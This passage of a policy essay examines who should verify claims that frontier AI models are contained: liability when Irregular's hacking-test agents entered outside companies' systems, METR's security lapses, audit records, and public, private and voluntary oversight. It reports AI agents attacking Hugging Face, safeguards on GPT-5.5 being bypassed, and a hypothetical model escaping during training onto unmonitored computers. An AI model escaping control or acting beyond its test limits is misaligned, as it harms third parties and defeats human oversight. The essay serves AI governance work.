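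The companies whose systems the models entered could sue Irregular, the developer or both. A contract between Irregular and the developer may decide which of them pays in the end, but it can't remove the companies' right to sue. A duty of care should be easier to establish here than in the hospital case, because whoever runs a hacking test controls where the agents can go. The model cannot pay damages, and its poor judgement would be a weak excuse for the people who gave it a hard target and an open connection.

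Checking a sample of test records would probably not have caught the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who picked 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. An alarm on outgoing traffic could have caught all six, so the lack of an alarm is a stronger reason for blame than the failure to read every record.

A fault at one supplier, Irregular, affected four competing clients, but each learned of it and disclosed it on its own schedule, and other clients may have had no warning. Irregular could reasonably keep a client's name private while publishing the fault and the number of incidents, but commercial pressure may not force it to do so. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with the company and supporting its analysis,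 and describes it as one of few specialised suppliers. A licensing body could require incident reports from every auditor and warn all the clients at once, though California's laws do not yet require these reports.

Public bodies can cause the same harm. AISI did in July, though it gave a more complete account than Irregular did. Immunity might not protect an American institute in such a case, because a court could well treat an internet connection accidentally left open as ordinary carelessness rather than policy.

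### Secrets in the evaluator's hands

Evaluators can also do harm by losing what developers give them. According to METR (2026), an attacker stole one of its keys to public models in March and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The researcher who had exposed the key had no access to sensitive material. METR did not notice the theft at first, partly because its normal tests use models heavily and partly because a developer had given it the credits free, so it received no bill. That developer bore most of the cost of METR's mistake.

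In May METR faced a more serious risk. While attackers were probing its systems, a flaw in a public website left unpublished test data open to anyone who found the flaw. The data included some output from sensitive models, which METR had put there by accident. METR paid a reward to the independent researcher who reported the flaw, and found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR then separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added monitoring. It also disclosed that it had shown its account to several AI companies before publication and changed some wording at their request.

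Developers worry that outside evaluators, as well as hackers, could expose their secrets. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack could not see the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times. In the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring system, outside evaluators used company devices that "never left the premises", The Straits Times reported. This precaution is better than barring evaluators from the relevant files because it protects secrets without limiting what they may conclude.

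If an evaluator leaks a developer's secrets, the developer can enforce its contract and identify what it lost. The hospitals in the earlier example had no contract and no clear duty of care to rely on. An evaluator therefore has more to fear from revealing too much than from missing a danger, and will tend to take more care to protect secrets than to warn of dangers. A right to report dangers to a regulator would help correct this.

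### Records that make blame traceable

The hospitals' lawyers would need to know whether the evaluator missed the danger, never had a chance to see it, or warned the developer to no effect. They would find most of this in five kinds of record made during the evaluation.

An evaluation's scope should name the model version, the question and the dates. METR's spring report on four companies, for instance, states a one-month "assessment window". If the hospitals received a model from a later training run, the evaluator made no claim about that model, and the developer has to explain why it relied on the report.

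A record of refused access shows what the evaluator asked to see and did not get. Transluce will publish what it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. If a developer refused to hand over logs that would have revealed the danger, most of the blame should shift from the evaluator to the developer.

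Redactions need a similar record, with the reason for each and the evaluator's view of its importance. Drafts matter too, because a developer can weaken a report by commenting on it, without redacting anything. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes an appendix on the review process and the differences between its two versions. The unredacted text should also go to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, who could produce it if a court asked.

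Expiry conditions state when a conclusion stops applying. An evaluator might write that her conclusion lapses after six months, or as soon as the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or changes the monitoring. Without such a condition, the developer can keep citing the report after the system has changed, and the evaluator may be blamed for a model she never evaluated.

Disagreement among evaluators is easily lost from the record. If four members of a team of six think that a model's odd behaviour was a configuration error and two think it was an attempt to escape, the published report will probably give only the majority's view. The other two should be able to attach a signed dissent, as a judge can, and the developer should have to answer it in writing before using the model.

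## The arguments for public, private and mixed verification

Almost everyone in this debate, including the largest developers, now says that outsiders should check AI systems. They disagree about whether those outsiders should be officials or private auditors, and whether developers may refuse them. These questions are separate, because a government can require audits but leave the work to private firms, and a public institute can depend on developers' invitations to test models, as AISI does.

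### Public bodies

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes the most systematic case for official auditors. It compares nine existing inspection systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and at government contractors. The ninth is the European system for auditing large online platforms.

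Stein and colleagues call an audit critical if the risks are severe and hard to predict, checking a claim is costly, and the auditor has to handle sensitive information. They argue that officials, or experts appointed by officials, should do critical audits because independence matters more than efficiency in these cases. They then ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private auditors have the advantage if there is a lot to check and the tests reveal nothing sensitive. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

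In their comparison, officials judge cybersecurity at nuclear plants, which have few operators and where a failure could be catastrophic. Private bodies do most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous and much less dangerous. Like nuclear power, advanced AI involves few companies and sensitive tests, though the authors acknowledge that the severity of its risks is disputed. The table shows how they would divide the work and which of the four claims about containment each kind of audit helps to check.

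| Kind of audit | Who should do it | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical risks that use a model's internals or extensive tooling | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Ability and tendency |
| Standard benchmarks that need only a customer's access | Private auditors under public oversight | Ability |
| Security of systems and data | Private auditors under public oversight, except for some sensitive work | Controls and security of the weights |
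| Company governance | Private auditors under public oversight | Controls |

The exception for sensitive security work could be large. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal model weights, so officials may want to do much of the security audit themselves.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of audit staff. They scaled the staffing of comparable agencies to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they call the result rough. Technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. At that proportion, an AI agency with 300 auditors would need at least 210 specialists. So few people do this work now that the agency would have to train many of its own.

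The comparison shows how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the nine systems were effective. Formal responsibility is also a poor guide to who does the work. They class aviation as an industry with high public involvement, yet the American regulator had left most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

Their argument about learning is more persuasive. In aviation, medicine and several other industries, officials gained experience through continued access, wrote clearer standards, and over time left more of the auditing to private bodies. If AI follows this pattern, officials should take part in the deepest tests now, while they are not yet standardised, and leave the routine ones to private bodies later.

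### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the verification. They argue that society should not rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep up with AI. But they also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

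One proposal is to create demand for audits partly through government purchasing. A developer that wanted to sell its model to a hospital system or an army would have to show an audit first. This would give the state some influence without requiring every developer to get an audit, but only over companies that want to sell to it.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both recommend that private auditors do much of the work under a public overseer. Robert Trager of Oxford University co-wrote both, although the second states that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The papers differ mainly on who should carry out the deepest tests of the most dangerous abilities.

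The case for private auditors depends on them having more expertise and working faster than officials. METR and Apollo Research certainly have more expertise than most government departments. But AISI quickly got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, which shows that a government can have good testers too. And private firms are not always fast, judging by the long wait for Scale AI's chemistry benchmark.

Private evaluators also need paying customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay evaluators, and said they need "a viable business model". If developers are free to decline an audit, auditors have to appeal to the companies they check. The private model therefore works best when the law requires audits, or when buyers and insurers refuse to deal with unaudited companies.

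### Voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration argues that strict rules would slow American developers. Sriram Krishnan, then an outgoing White House adviser, said there would be no "FDA for AI", meaning no powerful central regulator. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his argument that heavy regulation could weaken America's lead over China. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advised the president on AI until March, puts that lead at only six to nine months.

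Supporters can also argue that rules go out of date. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to meet regularly and set standards, which they can revise much faster than Congress can amend a law. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Companies would then have tried the methods before they became law.

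Voluntary cooperation has spread quickly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the American testing centre's parent department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI signed four outside assessors within ten weeks of Altman's promise, whereas California's ban on unregistered auditors does not start until 2029.

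*toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on an AI forum, offers Euro NCAP as a precedent. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily because they benefit from strong ratings. But these ratings supplement minimum safety standards that the law requires every car to meet before sale. Testing a developer's internal model also requires the developer's permission, whereas anyone can buy a car and crash it.

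The claim about delay depends on how long a check takes and what the company does in the meantime. A three-month review before release would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, while the 20 working days that the European Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations would use up roughly a tenth to a sixth. If the company trains its next model while it waits, each model would come out a month late, but the delay would not grow with each release. An order to stop training would delay the company far more, which is a reason to reserve such orders for serious evidence.

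The administration has also shown that companies can face intervention even without rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, and that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported deregulation then complained that the president's improvised crackdown was worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. A published rule with a known procedure might well have harmed Anthropic less.

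*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and punishes them if they choose badly. But like insurance, it falls short because uncontrolled proliferation could cause more damage than a company can pay for, and courts act only after the harm.

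Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warns that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that protect them from competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This is a good argument against expensive requirements for small developers. It is weaker against duties that apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, because those companies can easily afford an audit.

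### Binding duties

The evaluators' own case for firmer rules is the open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist. The letter sets five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer:

- Evaluators are independent, control what they write, and disclose conflicts of interest.
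- Developers admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on their funding after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

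The letter asks for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", but does not demand a law. The fourth condition is the best argument for one, because a developer's promise not to retaliate matters most after a damaging report, when the developer has the strongest reason to break it or let the contract lapse.

Evaluators have an interest in these conditions. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and former jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers,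 and because it cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. If Bak-Coleman is right, meeting the standard does not establish that an evaluator is independent, which is also a reason for someone other than evaluators and developers to write the rules.

Presidents and ministers made a broader appeal three days after the letter. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. The signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement had 22 signatories when it was published, and the number of supporting countries later rose to nearly 30, according to the Finnish foreign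 ministry.

The statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The statement's request to companies uses the word "mandatory" but does not specify who would enforce it. Testing before deployment might not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

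Britain and France did sign the later Paris Declaration of 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent evaluation. The developers' duty to support evaluators is weaker because it applies "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That promise doesn't cover a model that has already spread beyond their control, so it helps only if they shut the model down before that happens.

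According to a Reuters report cited by Freedom Bunker, negotiators from both parties in Congress are working on a power to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge these blocks in court. Sacks fears that a federal department with this power would use it to suppress opinions it dislikes. A broad power over "unsafe" models could be abused in this way. That would be much harder if officials could block a model only with evidence that it can escape, and a judge quickly reviewed their decision.

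The Center for Democracy and Technology worries that compulsory assessments lead companies to do the minimum. This is plausible if the law prescribes a checklist, because a company can complete the list and stop. But voluntary tests can also be done for show, as Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that a legal duty can produce fairly honest reports if companies do not choose their own auditors. A law could also require developers to admit evaluators and answer their questions but let the evaluators choose the tests, which would give companies less of a minimum to aim for.

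### One claim, four checkers

Suppose a Californian developer says its new model cannot spread outside its control. The developer believes this but has overlooked two problems. An early version of the model reached the open internet during training, which an engineer mentioned only in an internal chat. The company's monitoring also misses one group of computers, where the model now helps with research.

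An invited evaluator with terms like METR's at Anthropic could find both problems by reading the chat and asking how the monitoring works. One with terms like Apollo's at OpenAI would have no access to the chat and might never hear about the early version. Either evaluator could warn the developer and publish a finding, subject to redactions, but neither could make the developer stop using the model.

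A government institute would probably receive a version of the model without safeguards shortly before release. The institute might show that the model can break out of a test network, which would disprove the claim about ability. But it would have no reason to know about the unmonitored computers unless the developer told it.

To sell the model in Europe, the developer has to explain its safety decision to the AI Office. Officials can demand incident records and the model itself. But the developer wrote the explanation without knowing about either problem, so officials would have to ask the right questions to uncover them. If they did, the Commission could keep the model off the European market while it kept running in California.

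An auditor with a Californian credential might have the best chance of finding the unmonitored computers, because a methodical auditor would start with a list of every system the monitoring should cover and check each one. The auditor would be less likely to find the chat message, and under current law would report only to the developer.

| Checker | What it sees | Who can refuse | Who can stop the model | Who learns the result |
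|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | What the contract allows, from selected records to nearly everything a risk team sees | The developer | The developer | The developer; the public, after redactions |
| Government institute | The model, often without safeguards; sometimes secret intelligence | The developer | The developer | The developer and ministers; the public, if the institute publishes |
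| European regulator | Documents and, on demand, the model and its infrastructure | Nobody lawfully; a refusal can bring a fine | The Commission, on the European market; the developer elsewhere | The regulator and the developer; the public receives at most a summary |
| Licensed Californian auditor | What the developer provides, with any material gaps noted in the report | The developer, by not hiring one | The developer; the state too, if California adopts its November proposals | The developer; state regulators too, under the same proposals |

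The evaluator most likely to find both problems has no power to stop the model, and the regulator with the strongest powers cannot easily reach the place where the model runs. The developer could solve this problem by voluntarily acting on a good report, but that is harder to rely on if it disagrees with the report or would lose a great deal by stopping the model.

The public could learn more than the table suggests without learning how to exploit the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to report uncertainty and limitations but withhold details that could enable misuse. Here an evaluator could say that the monitoring had missed a group of computers used by the model, and whether the developer had fixed the gap, without identifying the computers.

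### Dividing the work

Each checker lacks something that another has, so one proposal is to divide the work. Researchers would design the tests, licensed auditors would apply them, and the state would guarantee access and act on the results. A university group could then develop a test without negotiating with every company for access, and an auditor who found a danger would not have to decide whether to ban the product.

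Parts of this already exist. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing institutes, advises outside evaluators on running tests that others have designed. It focuses on automated tests of what models can do, such as multiple-choice questions. The forum post that cites Euro NCAP suggests that companies give their private tests to third parties, who would run them and share the results but keep the tests secret.

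The division would work less well for containment, because inventing a test and applying it are hard to separate. A tester has to adapt the tools to each new model to draw out what it can do, and decide whether an odd result was an attempt to escape. A fixed list of tests could easily miss a tendency that nobody expected, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, so auditors need the skill and authority to run other tests.

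Researchers would also need to learn what auditors find. If only auditors could see a company's incident records, researchers would keep writing tests for old failures. Stein and colleagues warn that private bodies with inside access may have little incentive to share what they learn, and they want the law to give public bodies access to information held by auditors as well as by companies. The state could then remove trade secrets from this information and share the rest with researchers.

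Another weak point is the handover to the state, which may make little use of what it receives, as Gujarat's regulator did. An AI regulator might do the same with a technical report on a model's odd behaviour if it had no staff who could repeat the test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, since a state can guarantee access without obtaining a useful result. If auditors did the testing, the state would need fewer specialists, but it would still need some.

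The three groups would also overlap. METR, for example, designs tests, runs them and advises the European AI Office. Some overlap is unavoidable with so few experts, but if the same people write a test, run it and advise the state on the result, dividing the work among three groups offers little protection against a shared mistake.

The greatest difficulty is speed. Suppose researchers need two months to design a new test, auditors need one month to run it, and officials need two weeks to decide what to do. That might be fast enough for an annual review, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took three days. In an emergency, the developer's own staff have to detect the problem and shut the model down, whoever holds the legal power. Outside checkers can help beforehand by holding unannounced drills and timing the shutdown.

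For tests that nobody has standardised, Stein and colleagues suggest a single team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. This would avoid many of the delays and misunderstandings of a handover, but it would also put the developer's staff on the team that judges its model. The officials and experts would therefore need to be able to publish a conclusion without the developer's agreement.
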